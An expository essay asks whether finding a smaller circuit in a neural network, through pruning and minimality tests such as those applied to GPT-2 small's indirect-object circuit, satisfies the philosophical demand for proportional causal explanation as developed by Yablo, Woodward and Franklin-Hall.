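# Why a smaller circuit is not a coarser-grained explanation

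## Circuits, interventions and the grain of a description

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, a branch of machine learning, try to explain what a trained neural network does by examining the computation inside it. Anyone with a copy of a network can read every number it computes between an input and an output, but a modern language model computes billions of them, and listing them does not explain why the model answered as it did. So researchers usually choose one narrow behaviour, search for the parts of the network that produce it, and offer those parts and their connections, called a circuit, as the explanation. When two circuits reproduce the behaviour equally well, researchers generally prefer the one with fewer parts.

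Many philosophers who write about causal explanation hold that an explanation should describe a cause at the level of detail that matters to the effect, a demand they call proportionality. This sounds similar to the preference for smaller circuits, but it is less clear whether finding a smaller circuit helps satisfy proportionality. Stating that question exactly requires some vocabulary.

### Variables, values and interventions

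A causal model is a list of variables, with a rule for each that gives its value from the values of the others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) uses a gas grill as its example. The flame is a variable with four possible values, off (0), low (1), medium (2) and high (3). The igniter is another variable, with the values not pressed (0) and pressed (1). The rules are products. Flame equals gas level times igniter, so there is no flame when the igniter is at 0, whatever the gas level. The doneness of the meat depends in turn on the flame.

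An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value by overriding that variable's own rule and leaving every other rule alone. Suppose the knob is on high and someone forces the flame to low by other means. The meat comes out rare, because its rule still takes the flame as input. The gas level stays where it was, because the change travels only forwards. (Someone who merely saw a low flame, without having forced it, would have reason to conclude something about the knob.)

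A neural network can be described in the same way. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) treat each neuron as a variable that can take any real number as its value. Its rule is the arithmetic set by the network's weights, typically a weighted sum of earlier neurons followed by a simple nonlinear function. The value a neuron takes on a particular input is its activation. To intervene, a researcher stops the computation partway, overwrites an activation and lets the remaining layers run. Nobody can intervene on an economy or a brain nearly as precisely, which is one reason Geiger and colleagues think claims about the insides of networks can meet a high standard of proof.

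### Components and circuits

The running example uses GPT-2 small, a language model with 117 million parameters that OpenAI released in 2019. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), keeps a vector of numbers at each token position, and passes these vectors through twelve layers. Each layer has twelve attention heads, which carry information from one token position to another, and one MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, which works on each position separately. Every head and MLP block takes the current vectors as input and adds its output to them, so a part in an early layer can affect any part in a later one. At the end, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every possible next token.

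A component is whatever part of the network the analyst treats as one unit, such as a whole attention head or a single neuron. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, reconstructed the order in which earlier researchers had worked. They first picked a behaviour, a set of inputs that elicits it and a way to score it. Then they decided how finely to divide the network. After that, they removed as many components and connections as they could while preserving the behaviour, and worked out what the remaining ones do. If the result did not satisfy them, they repeated the process with slightly different inputs or a different division. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, likewise list choosing the granularity, locating the circuit and interpreting its components as separate steps.

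The choice of unit affects both how consistent a circuit is across inputs and how specific it is to a task. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, divided the same five language models in two ways. Counting heads and whole MLP blocks gave between 234 and 1,188 units per model; counting single neurons gave between 229,376 and 350,208. For each input they kept the highest-scoring tenth of the units, then measured how much of that circuit recurred in at least half of the inputs for the same task. By one scoring method, the median was 88.6% for heads and blocks and 3.9% for neurons. But ablating the head-and-block circuit for one task harmed other tasks almost as much as ablating their own circuits did, whereas the neuron circuits were far more specific. Li and Subramani concluded that heads and blocks are too coarse to isolate the mechanism of one task and that neurons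 are too fine to characterise a task in general. However, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that about 200 neurons nearly suffice to make verbs agree with their subjects in a model of eight billion parameters.

A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections, under a chosen way of dividing the model, that someone claims is responsible for a given behaviour. The connections matter as well as the components. When Bayat Makou and colleagues kept every outgoing connection of the selected components, instead of only the selected connections, the apparent accuracy of their circuits rose by as much as 85 percentage points.

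### Switching components off

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studies how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The correct next word is "Mary", the indirect object, rather than "John", the subject. Across 100,000 such sentences, the model gave the indirect object a higher logit than the subject 99.3% of the time, and the average difference between the two logits was 3.56. Wang and colleagues used this average logit difference to judge their circuit.

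To learn what an attention head contributes to the lead, a researcher ablates it, which means replacing its activation with one of several uninformative substitutes.

Zero ablation sets the head's output to 0. Wang and colleagues got noisy results this way, perhaps because 0 is an arbitrary value and later components may rely on the head's average output as a constant. They instead used mean ablation, which replaces the head's output with its average over a set of reference inputs. Their reference sentences had the same grammatical templates but three unrelated names, so no name occurred twice. Averaging over these sentences removes information that varies between them, such as which name a head is passing on, and keeps information they share, such as the fact that the head is passing on a name.

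Resample ablation replaces a head's activation with the one it has on a single other input. The argument for it, which Conmy and colleagues report and accept, is that replacing activations with zeros or averages can push a network into states that no real input would produce. Resampling is a kind of interchange intervention, in which researchers run the network on a source input, store an activation, and insert it while the network runs on a different, base input. An interchange intervention can plant information as well as erase it. If a set of heads carries the answer, inserting their activations from a sentence whose answer is "Alice" should make the model output "Alice".

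A circuit's head count means little unless we know which test produced it. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) used the planting test to look for the smallest set of heads in GPT-2 small that carries the answer on this task. Three heads suffice and no pair does, whereas the circuit that Wang and colleagues published has 26. These results don't conflict, because the three heads work inside an otherwise intact network, while the 26 have to produce the answer with all the other heads ablated.

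### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria for a circuit, and most later work has kept the names.

Faithfulness is how closely the circuit alone, with the rest of the components ablated, reproduces what the full network does on the task. The 26-head circuit came within 0.46 of the full model's logit difference of 3.56, so it achieved 87% of the performance. "Alone" needs a qualification, since Wang and colleagues ablated only attention heads and left every MLP block running; with all the MLP blocks after the first one knocked out, the model cannot do the task. A later convention, which Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, adopt for a benchmark of interpretability methods, measures the circuit against a floor:

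$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m$ is the score on the task, $C$ is the circuit, $M$ is the full model and $\varnothing$ is the model with every component ablated. A value of 1 means the circuit scores the same as the full model, and a value of 0 means it scores no better than the fully ablated model.

Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, retested the 26 heads using a ratio of this form. The ratio was 0.956 with mean ablation, 0.644 with resample ablation, and 0.906 with optimal ablation, which replaces activations with constants tuned to keep the output close to the full model's. The same circuit can therefore score very well or only moderately, depending on the ablation method. On the sentences where GPT-2 small wrongly prefers the subject, the circuit under mean ablation made the same mistake only 15.2% of the time.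 An average over all sentences barely reflects this mismatch, because the model rarely errs on this task.

A circuit is complete if it includes everything the network uses for the task. If a network contains two identical sub-circuits working in parallel, either of which would be enough, one of them alone is perfectly faithful but incomplete. Wang and colleagues therefore remove the same components from the circuit and the full model and compare the scores, which should stay close whichever of the circuit's components they remove. Their own circuit passed when they chose the components at random or one functional class at a time, but failed when they searched for bad cases, with a gap of up to 3.09. Arora and colleagues use "completeness" for a different test, in which ablating only the circuit should destroy the behaviour.

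Minimality requires that a circuit contain no unnecessary components. All 26 heads in Wang and colleagues' circuit met this requirement, but the test allowed a head's contribution to be measured after other heads had been removed, and some heads contributed only about 1% of the original logit difference.

### Twenty-six heads, seven classes, three steps

The circuit contains 18% of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads. Wang and colleagues prefer to count pairs of a head and a token position, because a head in the circuit matters only at particular places in the sentence. By that count, the circuit is 1.1% of the total.

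Wang and colleagues found the heads by working backwards from the output. Their main tool, path patching, resamples a head's activation but lets the change reach only a chosen target, such as the final logits, without passing through other heads. Three heads stood out for directly raising the right name's lead. On average, they directed 0.59 of their attention to the indirect object. When the researchers simulated full attention to a name, the heads' output placed that name among the five top-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, against less than 20% for an average head, so they called the three heads "Name Movers". They then used path patching to find which heads influence the Name Movers, and continued back towards the input until they had identified seven classes of heads.

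| Class | What its heads do |
|---|---|
| Previous Token Heads | Copy information about a name to the position just after it |
| Duplicate Token Heads | Signal, at the second "John", that the name has occurred before, and where |
| Induction Heads | Supply the same signal by another route, using the output of the Previous Token Heads |
| S-Inhibition Heads (4) | Bring the signal to the end of the sentence and turn the Name Movers' attention away from the subject |
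| Name Mover Heads (3) | Attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output |
| Negative Name Mover Heads (2) | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup Name Mover Heads (8) | Take over the copying when the Name Movers are out of action |

Wang and colleagues also say what all of this amounts to. The circuit, they claim, implements a three-step algorithm:

1. Identify all the names so far (Mary, John, John).
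2. Remove every name that occurs more than once (John).
3. Output the name that remains (Mary).

"Interpretability in the Wild" describes how GPT-2 small identifies the indirect object in three steps: identify the names in the sentence, remove any that are duplicated, and output the one that remains. The paper matches these steps with the Duplicate Token, S-Inhibition and Name Mover Heads, respectively. The match is a little loose at the first step, because the Duplicate Token Heads detect a repetition and do not list the names.

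Wang and colleagues describe one computation in three ways, as 26 heads, as seven classes of heads and as an algorithm with three steps. They selected the heads by using path patching to propose them and mean ablation of all the others to check them. They arrived at the classes and the algorithm by asking what each head does and grouping those that do the same job. The seven classes still contain all 26 heads.

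The three descriptions differ in grain, which is how finely a description distinguishes the states of a system. A model of the grill with a four-valued flame has a finer grain than one in which the flame is either lit or unlit. Geiger and colleagues describe one small computation twice. The task is to look at two pairs of shapes and answer "true" if both pairs match or neither does. Their algorithm has a true-or-false variable for each pair, which represents whether that pair matches. Their hand-built network does the same job with four neurons in place of each of those variables, and every neuron has a real number as its value. The network description is finer because it has more variables and more possible values for each.

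The same contrast holds for the indirect object task. An attention head's activation is a long list of real numbers, and two runs in which those numbers differ slightly put the head in different states. Those states count as the same in the third step of the algorithm if "Mary" is the name that remains in both runs. There is no natural finest grain here either. Wang and colleagues remark that their units are coarser than those in an earlier definition of circuits, which used features, meaning directions in activation space that stand for something recognisable.

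A researcher who finds a description too detailed can prune it or regroup it. Pruning removes components, by ablating them and checking that the behaviour survives. Regrouping replaces several components, or several of their values, with one more abstract variable or value. Mueller and colleagues run separate competitions for methods that locate a circuit's components and for methods that match parts of a network with the variables of a simpler causal model. The score in the first competition accounts for size by measuring faithfulness for circuits that range from a thousandth of the network's connections to all of them. Researchers often present a smaller circuit as a simpler explanation, and it is simpler in that it has fewer components. The dispute is over whether removing components brings a description any closer to the kind that the seven classes and the three steps exemplify.

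## The view that a smaller circuit explains better

Suppose a causal model of the gas grill also includes the colour of its lid. Repainting the lid never changes how the meat turns out, so an explanation of why the meat is rare should leave out the lid's colour. Proponents of small circuits apply the same reasoning to the parts of a network. If researchers ablate an attention head and the model still completes sentences exactly as before, the head makes no difference to the behaviour, and an explanation that includes it wrongly gives it a role.

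A small circuit also takes less time to study. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) spent about a researcher-day on each of three circuits that they had already pruned and had picked because they looked simple. At that rate, nobody could work through the circuits that an earlier method built from learned features, because those circuits had thousands of components and hundreds of thousands of connections.

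Irrelevant components can also mislead researchers. A researcher who finds a head in a circuit will look for its function and may settle on a plausible one even if the head contributes nothing to the task. Wang and colleagues said they tested minimality partly to make sure they had not interpreted irrelevant parts of GPT-2 small.

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) write in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* that smaller circuits are, by common convention, considered more interpretable, and they cite seven papers in support. Some researchers build this preference into the definition of circuit discovery. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery*, define it as finding the smallest part of the network whose error on a task stays within a set tolerance of the full model's.

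### Minimality as a check on padding

Wang and colleagues' test is more permissive than that definition. Let $F(C)$ be the average logit difference when only the circuit $C$ is running. A component $v$ passes if there is some set $K$ of other components in the circuit for which the following quantity is large:

$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$$

In words, the researcher first removes $K$ and then measures how much difference it makes to remove $v$ as well.

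The set $K$ accounts for backups. When a network runs two identical sub-circuits in parallel, removing a component from one has no effect while the other is intact. But if $K$ is the whole second sub-circuit, every component of the first becomes indispensable. Both copies therefore pass, as Wang and colleagues want, since the network uses both.

So having the fewest heads does not make a circuit do better on the test. Wang and colleagues also tried a circuit about half the size of their 26-head one, without the Backup and Negative Name Movers. The smaller circuit's logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, while the larger circuit's was off by 0.46. They still preferred the larger circuit, because it was easier to show that the smaller one was incomplete.

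The test does not specify how large a difference has to be. Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, treated this as a statistical question. They added randomly chosen connections to a circuit and tested whether removing one of the circuit's own connections changed performance more than removing some of the added ones. They applied this and other tests to six published circuits. The circuits hard-coded into a model matched the ideal, while those discovered in trained models matched it to varying degrees.

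### Four notions of a minimal circuit

Hadad and colleagues distinguish four ways in which a circuit can be minimal. All four depend on a yes-or-no test of faithfulness, such as whether the circuit's output stays within a tolerance of the full network's.

Their example is a tiny network built on XOR (written $\oplus$), an operation on two binary values that gives 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Any value XORed with itself gives 0, so equal values cancel in pairs. The network has inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ and combines the values of six components by XOR:

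$$v_1 = x_2, \quad v_2 = v_3 = x_1, \quad v_4 = v_5 = x_1 \oplus x_2, \quad v_6 = x_2 \oplus x_2 = 0$$

The second and third components cancel, as do the fourth and fifth, and the sixth is always 0, so the network outputs $x_2$. A circuit counts as faithful here only if it also outputs $x_2$ on every input when the components outside it are set to 0.

| Notion | What it requires of a faithful circuit | Example |
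|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | There is at least one component whose removal breaks faithfulness | $v_1, v_2, v_3, v_4, v_5$ |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks faithfulness | $v_1, v_2, v_3$ |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any component or group of components breaks faithfulness | $v_2, v_4$ |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer components | $v_1$ |

The component $v_1$ outputs $x_2$ on its own, and no smaller circuit could. The pair $v_2, v_4$ also outputs $x_2$, since $x_1 \oplus (x_1 \oplus x_2) = x_2$. Neither member does so alone, so the pair is subset-minimal although it is twice the smallest possible size. In the circuit $v_1, v_2, v_3$, removing either $v_2$ or $v_3$ leaves the other with nothing to cancel it, and the output becomes $x_1 \oplus x_2$. Removing $v_1$ makes the output 0. But removing $v_2$ and $v_3$ together leaves $v_1$, which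 is faithful, so this circuit is locally minimal but not subset-minimal.

Hadad and colleagues say the five-component circuit meets only the weakest requirement. This seems to be a mistake, because removing any one of the five components changes the output, which makes the circuit locally minimal too. The full network is a better example of a circuit that is only quasi-minimal, because it still works without $v_6$ but not without $v_1$.

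Taken together, the two identical sub-circuits pass the test Wang and colleagues used but meet none of these four notions of minimality. With both copies present, no single component is indispensable, so the combination is not even quasi-minimal. Anyone who adopts one of the four notions will discard a working part of the network because it has a duplicate.

### Searching for a minimal circuit

The standard way to find a small circuit is greedy pruning:

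1. Start with the full network and put its components in some order, usually from the output back towards the input.
2. Remove the next component and test whether what remains is faithful.
3. If it is, leave the component out; otherwise put it back.
4. Continue to the end of the list.

One pass takes one faithfulness check per component, or 144 checks for the attention heads of GPT-2 small. Repeating the passes until no more components can be removed guarantees a locally minimal circuit, but the number of checks grows with the square of the number of components (at most 10,440 checks for 144 heads). A binary search, which removes large stretches of the list at once, needs about eight checks but guarantees only quasi-minimality. Trying every subset of heads would take about $2 \times 10^{43}$ checks.

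Greedy pruning does badly on the XOR network. It can remove $v_6$, but removing any one of the other five components breaks faithfulness while the remaining four are in place. The search therefore ends with five components in any order, even after further passes, although one would be enough.

The trouble is that adding a component to a faithful circuit can make it unfaithful, as when $v_2$ joins $v_1$. Hadad and colleagues prove that if this never happens, a single greedy pass ends in a subset-minimal circuit. They also describe a faithfulness test with this property. It requires the circuit to match the network over a whole continuous region of inputs, whatever activations the removed components take from a region at least as large. (There is a further technical condition on how those activations combine.)

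Even a subset-minimal circuit may not be the smallest. To find the smallest, Hadad and colleagues look for blocking sets, which are groups of components from which every faithful circuit must contain at least one. Under the same condition on the faithfulness test, the smallest set of components that includes at least one from every blocking set is the smallest faithful circuit. Using only the small blocking sets gives a lower bound on its size.

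They tried these methods on four small image networks. For each batch of images, usually three, they ran greedy pruning twice. One run checked faithfulness only on the original images. The other used verification software to prove that the circuit stayed close to the network on those images and every slightly altered version of them. They then tested whether the circuits from the first run were also faithful on the altered images.

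| Image set | Components in the network | Average circuit size, images only | Share that held up | Average circuit size, with proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 31 neurons | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 |
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 72 filters | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 48 filters | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 |
| TaxiNet (runways) | 8 filters | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 |

All the circuits in the last column stayed faithful, by construction. They were only slightly larger, but the proofs made them slow to find, taking about 50 minutes per circuit on CIFAR-10 compared with a fraction of a second without proofs. On all four image sets, the smaller circuits were less reliable. Comparing two circuits by size is fair only if both have passed the same demanding test of faithfulness.

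In a separate experiment on single digits, Hadad and colleagues compared the size of the circuits found by greedy pruning with the lower bound from blocking sets. In some runs the greedy circuit matched the bound, so no smaller faithful circuit existed. Binary search finished sooner but returned larger circuits.

### Size as a score

The circuit track of the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues avoids having to choose one size by measuring faithfulness, $f$, at ten. If $C_k$ is the method's circuit with a proportion $k$ of the network's connections, the two scores are

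$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk$$

The integrated circuit performance ratio rewards methods that find the components that help with the task. The integrated circuit-model distance, for which 0 is the best score, rewards methods that find the components that reproduce the model's behaviour, including those that hurt performance. Mueller and colleagues say that this captures minimality and faithfulness at once.

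Under these definitions, though, very small circuits have little effect on a method's score. Circuits that keep less than 1% of the connections cover only 1% of the range of $k$, while those that keep at least half cover 50%. A method can therefore score well even if none of its very small circuits works.

In Mueller and colleagues' own comparison, the best methods either estimated each component's importance or learned which components to switch off. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), a report on a competition that used the benchmark, describes the track as a test of finding a minimal set of components. Entrants did particularly well by combining several methods and by filtering out components whose contribution was unstable.

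Gao and colleagues at OpenAI used circuit size more directly, as their main measure of how interpretable a model is. To train models with small circuits, they set all but the largest weights to zero after each training step. Their sparsest models kept only about one weight in a thousand. Each neuron in such a model has few connections, so a behaviour should involve few connections too.

Each component is as fine as the architecture allows, such as a single neuron or a single channel of an attention head, and each connection is one nonzero weight. The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks about Python code, such as predicting whether a string closes with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they pruned the model to the smallest circuit they could find that kept the prediction error below a fixed level. Averaged across tasks, the circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections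 as those in an ordinary, dense model that predicted code equally well overall.

Some of these circuits are small enough to read in full. The one for quotation marks has 12 components and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark and another distinguishes its type. An attention head then copies the type to the end of the string.

Judging by its circuit for nested lists, the model decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two by averaging an "open bracket" signal over the text so far to estimate the depth of nesting. This led to the prediction that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model treat a nested list as a flat one. Gao and colleagues found that it did, in the unpruned model and even in dense models of similar ability. This is probably the best evidence that small circuits help people understand a model. But the prediction depends on the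 signal being an average, which the researchers worked out by hand after pruning.

Sparse weights may also make individual connections easier to explain. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse models can be interpreted individually, far more than in dense models.

Gao and colleagues themselves call circuit size "only a proxy for interpretability". In one experiment, they replaced the activation of every component in a circuit with one of two values, to test whether it mattered only that the component was on or off. Some circuits still worked after this change and others did not. Making the weights sparser gave smaller circuits but generally made their components harder to reduce to two values, though the results were noisy. A circuit with fewer components can therefore need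 a finer description of each one.

Gao and colleagues also needed a step other than pruning to finish the nested-list circuit. Two successive attention layers wrote nearly the same signal to the same channel, so they deleted the later contribution and scaled up the earlier one to compensate, in effect treating the two as one component. They note that their pruning algorithm has no such operation and warn that using it carelessly could hide real differences between components.

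*Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the main comparison on three language tasks. Sparse models had clearly smaller circuits on two of them and a weaker advantage on the third. But Drori also pruned a model for a nonsense task, in which a sentence about a girl had to end in "when" and one about a boy in "is". A circuit of about 30 components got more than 95% of these right, compared with about 10 components for the sensible version, in which the endings were "she" and "he". The model had no reason to have learned the nonsense rule, so the pruning had apparently assembled a mechanism for it from unrelated parts. Drori concluded that researchers should not simply pursue smaller circuits with better task performance.

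### Pruning at several levels at once

Critics can object that counting components ignores their grain. A circuit of ten whole attention heads may contain a lot of irrelevant detail, while a circuit of neurons has thousands of components, which makes the larger structure impossible to see. The best reply within the pruning approach is to let the search determine the level at which to prune.

Haider and colleagues do this by attaching a mask to every unit at several levels of GPT-2 small: attention blocks, MLP blocks, individual attention heads, and the neurons inside both kinds of block. A mask is a number between 0 and 1. At 1 the unit keeps its activation on the original input, at 0 it gets the activation from an altered input with a different answer, and in between it gets a mixture. Training adjusts all roughly 55,000 masks together, rewarding the circuit for matching the full model's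 output and for getting the task right, and penalising it for every unit it keeps. Afterwards each mask becomes either 0 or 1, and switching off a block or head also switches off everything inside it.

On the indirect object task, the method removed 76% of the attention heads, half of the MLP blocks, and 60% to 85% of the neurons, depending on their type. Its accuracy was 95.8%. A leading method that prunes connections between heads and MLP blocks removed 43% of the heads and no MLP blocks, and its accuracy was 95.2%. On a task about which year can follow another, Haider and colleagues' circuit needed only nine heads. They conclude that many of the neurons that coarser methods keep are unnecessary.

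The smaller circuits were somewhat less faithful to the full model. On the indirect object task, the circuit's output probabilities diverged from the full model's by 0.47, compared with 0.17 for the connection-pruning method. On the task about years, the two methods were nearly equal.

This partly answers the objection, because a researcher no longer has to decide in advance whether heads or neurons are the right level for the whole network. If only a few neurons in an MLP block matter, the circuit will include only those neurons from the block. If the whole block is irrelevant, a single mask removes it.

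But the method uses the coarse units only as larger things to delete. If a block survives, the method then selects among its neurons, which makes the description of that block more detailed. No mask setting can merge neurons from different heads into one variable, or represent two different activations of a neuron as equivalent for the task. For example, the four S-Inhibition Heads in Wang and colleagues' circuit do one job together but are in two different layers. The method could keep or remove each head, but it has no unit that represents all four. Its levels are those of the transformer architecture, which engineers designed without any particular task in mind.

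### Choosing the units before the search

The same limit applies to every definition of minimality above. Each compares subsets of a graph that someone must first draw. Hadad and colleagues state that the user chooses the granularity. They chose neurons for the digit network and filters for the other three, to balance the difficulty of the search against the readability of the result. Mueller and colleagues typically use heads and MLP blocks, and Gao and colleagues use the finest units available.

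A defender of small circuits can accept this and still hold that, once the units are fixed, the circuit with fewer of them is better. That is reasonable, but which circuit is smallest then depends on the choice of units, which the search does not assess. In the XOR network, if an analyst treats $v_1$ and $v_2$ as a single component with the value $x_1 \oplus x_2$, no component outputs $x_2$ by itself, and the smallest faithful circuit has two components instead of one. If the analyst instead merges $v_2$ with $v_3$ and $v_4$ with $v_5$, both merged components are always 0, and greedy pruning, which previously stopped at five components, reduces the circuit to $v_1$. The network computes the same function in every case. Pruning could not have produced either regrouping, because it can only return some of the components it was given.

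## The view that proportionality is a different demand from size

If proportionality requires merging the right components and values, a researcher could prune perfectly and still describe the network at the wrong grain, because pruning cannot merge anything. This is the basic reason to think that proportionality and size are separate demands. But the philosophers who defined proportionality were writing about pigeons, pains and gases, so it takes some work to apply their definitions to circuits.

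### Enough for the effect and required by it

The philosopher Stephen Yablo introduced proportionality in 1992 to defend the idea that mental states cause behaviour. If the state of someone's brain was enough to make them wince, their pain can seem to have played no part. Yablo argues in *Superproportionality and Mind-Body Relations* that the pain may still be the better candidate for the cause, to the extent that the person would have winced even if a different brain state had underlain the same pain.

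In *Proportionality* (2021), the philosopher James Woodward retells Yablo's standard example about Sophie, a pigeon trained to peck at red targets of any shade, and only at those. She sees a scarlet target and pecks. It seems better to say that she pecked because the target was red than because it was scarlet, since she would also have pecked at a crimson one.

Yablo makes this precise with the idea of screening off. One candidate cause screens off another if the effect would still have occurred had the one occurred without the other. *Proportionality in Causation, Part I*, a survey of the literature, sets out Yablo's two conditions:

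- A cause is enough for an effect if it screens off every more specific version of itself.
- A cause is required for an effect if no more general version of itself screens it off.

A proportional cause is both enough for its effect and required for it. The target's being red is enough, because Sophie would still have pecked if it had been red but not scarlet. It is also required, because she would not have pecked if the target had been coloured but not red, so the more general property of being coloured does not screen it off. Being scarlet is enough but not required, and being coloured is not enough.

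Proportionality sometimes calls for more detail. Suppose a bolt snaps suddenly and a bridge collapses, but the bridge would have redistributed its load safely if the bolt had snapped gradually. Then the bolt's snapping is too general a cause, and its snapping suddenly is the proportional one.

Philosophers disagree about whether a disproportionate cause is a cause at all. In the essay on mind and body, Yablo says that every cause must be proportionate to its effect, but the survey quotes other passages in which Yablo treats proportionality as a reason to prefer one candidate cause over another. Woodward thinks that both claims about Sophie are true and that the one about red explains more. The argument about circuits requires only the weaker position, since one can prefer a coarser description without calling a fine-grained circuit false.

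A minimal faithful circuit is not necessarily a proportional cause. Minimality compares a circuit with its own subsets, whereas Yablo's two conditions compare a cause with more general and more specific versions of itself. The two demands are easy to confuse because Yablo's conditions closely resemble faithfulness and minimality: a faithful circuit is enough to produce the behaviour, and a minimal circuit contains only components the behaviour requires.

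Yablo distinguishes two kinds of part that correspond to these comparisons, writing that "extensive wholes exceed their parts in size, intensive wholes exceed their parts in strength". A hand is an extensive part of a body, and the Battle of the Bulge is an extensive part of the Second World War, because each is what remains when we restrict the whole to certain places and times. Socrates's drinking the hemlock is an intensive part of his guzzling it, because guzzling takes up no more room than drinking but also requires that the drinking be hurried.

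A circuit is an extensive part of a network, while being red is an intensive part of being scarlet. Work on proportionality is mostly about intensive parts. According to *Proportionality in Causation, Part I*, it mainly compares causes that differ in how much of what happens within a region they involve, with little discussion of causes that differ in the size of the region.

### Principle (P) and the scarlet/cyan variable

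Yablo's conditions apply to events and properties, which either occur or do not. A component of a network can take many values, so a version of proportionality for variables suits circuits better. Woodward proposed one in 2010, under the label (P). It builds on his account of causation, on which X causes Y if some intervention that changes X would also change Y. (P) adds an ideal that a causal claim can approach more or less closely:

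- (a) The claim gives accurate information about when the effect would take each of its possible values.
- (b) It gives only that information, so the cause has no alternative values that make no difference to the effect.

Franklin-Hall (2014), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, takes proportionality to require a one-to-one match between the values of the cause and those of the effect. The variable red/not-red matches peck/not-peck in this way, but a variable with a separate value for every shade does not, because changing the target from scarlet to crimson does not change the pecking.

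Franklin-Hall then introduces a variable with only two values, scarlet and cyan. Sophie pecks at scarlet and not at cyan, so this variable also matches the effect one to one, and (P) gives no reason to prefer red/not-red to it. One can construct such a variable by describing what actually happened as finely as one likes and pairing it with any equally specific alternative that would have changed the effect. The same method works for properties other than colour. If a pigeon pecks whenever someone puts at least 20 grams on its back, a variable with the values 30 grams and 10 grams also satisfies (P).

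Taken literally, (P) even favours the scarlet/cyan variable over one that covers every shade, although the latter carries all the same information and much more.

Franklin-Hall suspects that supporters of proportionality have been tacitly relying on a further requirement, exhaustivity. The values of the cause variable should cover the whole range of circumstances in which the effect, or its absence, could come about. Scarlet/cyan fails this requirement because it gives no information about crimson or green. (Franklin-Hall does not think exhaustivity rescues the idea, and objects that it favours lumping unrelated causes into one variable.)

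### Stating a false dependence and omitting a real one

Woodward (2018), in *Explanatory Autonomy*, accepts scarlet/cyan as a counterexample to (P), along with another from Lawrence Shapiro and Elliott Sober. In theirs, Y depends on X through a function that gives 6 both when X is 3 and when X is 22. Clause (b) counts this against any explanation in terms of X, but there is nothing wrong with saying that X's being 3 caused Y to be 6.

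His replacement, (P*), has no one-to-one requirement. We use it to compare causal claims about the same effect that use different variables. Each claim must meet the minimal condition that some intervention on the cause changes the effect. Under (P*), other things being equal, we should prefer the claims that more fully represent how the effect depends on its causes.

(P*) rests on a distinction between two faults, which Woodward calls falsity and omission. A claim is false if it states a dependence that does not exist. "Sophie pecks because the target is coloured" is false in this sense, since she doesn't peck at blue. Omission is leaving out a dependence that does exist. "Sophie pecks because the target is scarlet" omits that she would peck at other reds. The scarlet/cyan variable leaves out the other reds and also every non-red colour except cyan. Omission comes in degrees, and Woodward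 thinks proportionality does too.

The survey distinguishes three virtues in Woodward's successive formulations: exhaustivity, accuracy and parsimony. It illustrates them with a platform that collapses under too much weight, but they apply equally well to Sophie.

| Cause variable | Covers every shade? | Correct about the shades it covers? | Free of redundant values? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red / not red | Yes | Yes | Yes |
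| Scarlet / cyan | No | Yes | Yes |
| Scarlet / not scarlet | Yes | No | Yes |
| One value per shade | Yes | Yes | No |

(P*) omits the requirement in the last column, so Woodward concedes that a variable with one value for each shade can satisfy (P*) just as well as the red/not-red variable does.

Woodward reserves the word "proportionality" for omissions that come from a poor choice of variables. Smoking causes both lung cancer and yellow fingers. If a diagram shows only the arrow from smoking to yellow fingers, a dependence is missing, but no variable has the wrong grain. He admits that the distinction is somewhat arbitrary, because both faults leave out a real dependence. It is still useful for circuits, because a circuit can contain every head it should and still have variables of the wrong grain. A circuit that lacks a head the network relies on has the other fault, like the diagram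 without the arrow to lung cancer.

### Unconditional and conditional irrelevance

(P*) is a principle for comparing explanations. It doesn't tell us when a few coarse variables can stand in for many fine ones without losing anything. Woodward's answer to that question is conditional irrelevance. Call the effect E, the coarse variables X and the fine variables Y. The definition then takes four steps:

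1. Check that X is unconditionally relevant to E, which means that some intervention on it changes E.
2. Check that Y is unconditionally relevant to E as well.
3. Use an intervention to hold X at some value.
4. Intervene on Y in every way that is compatible with that value of X, and see whether E changes.

If E never changes at the last step, whatever the value of X, then Y is irrelevant to E conditional on X. In symbols, where $do$ marks an intervention, this last requirement is

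$$E(do(X = x,\ Y = y)) = E(do(X = x,\ Y = y'))$$

for every value $x$ and every pair of values $y$ and $y'$ that are compatible with it.

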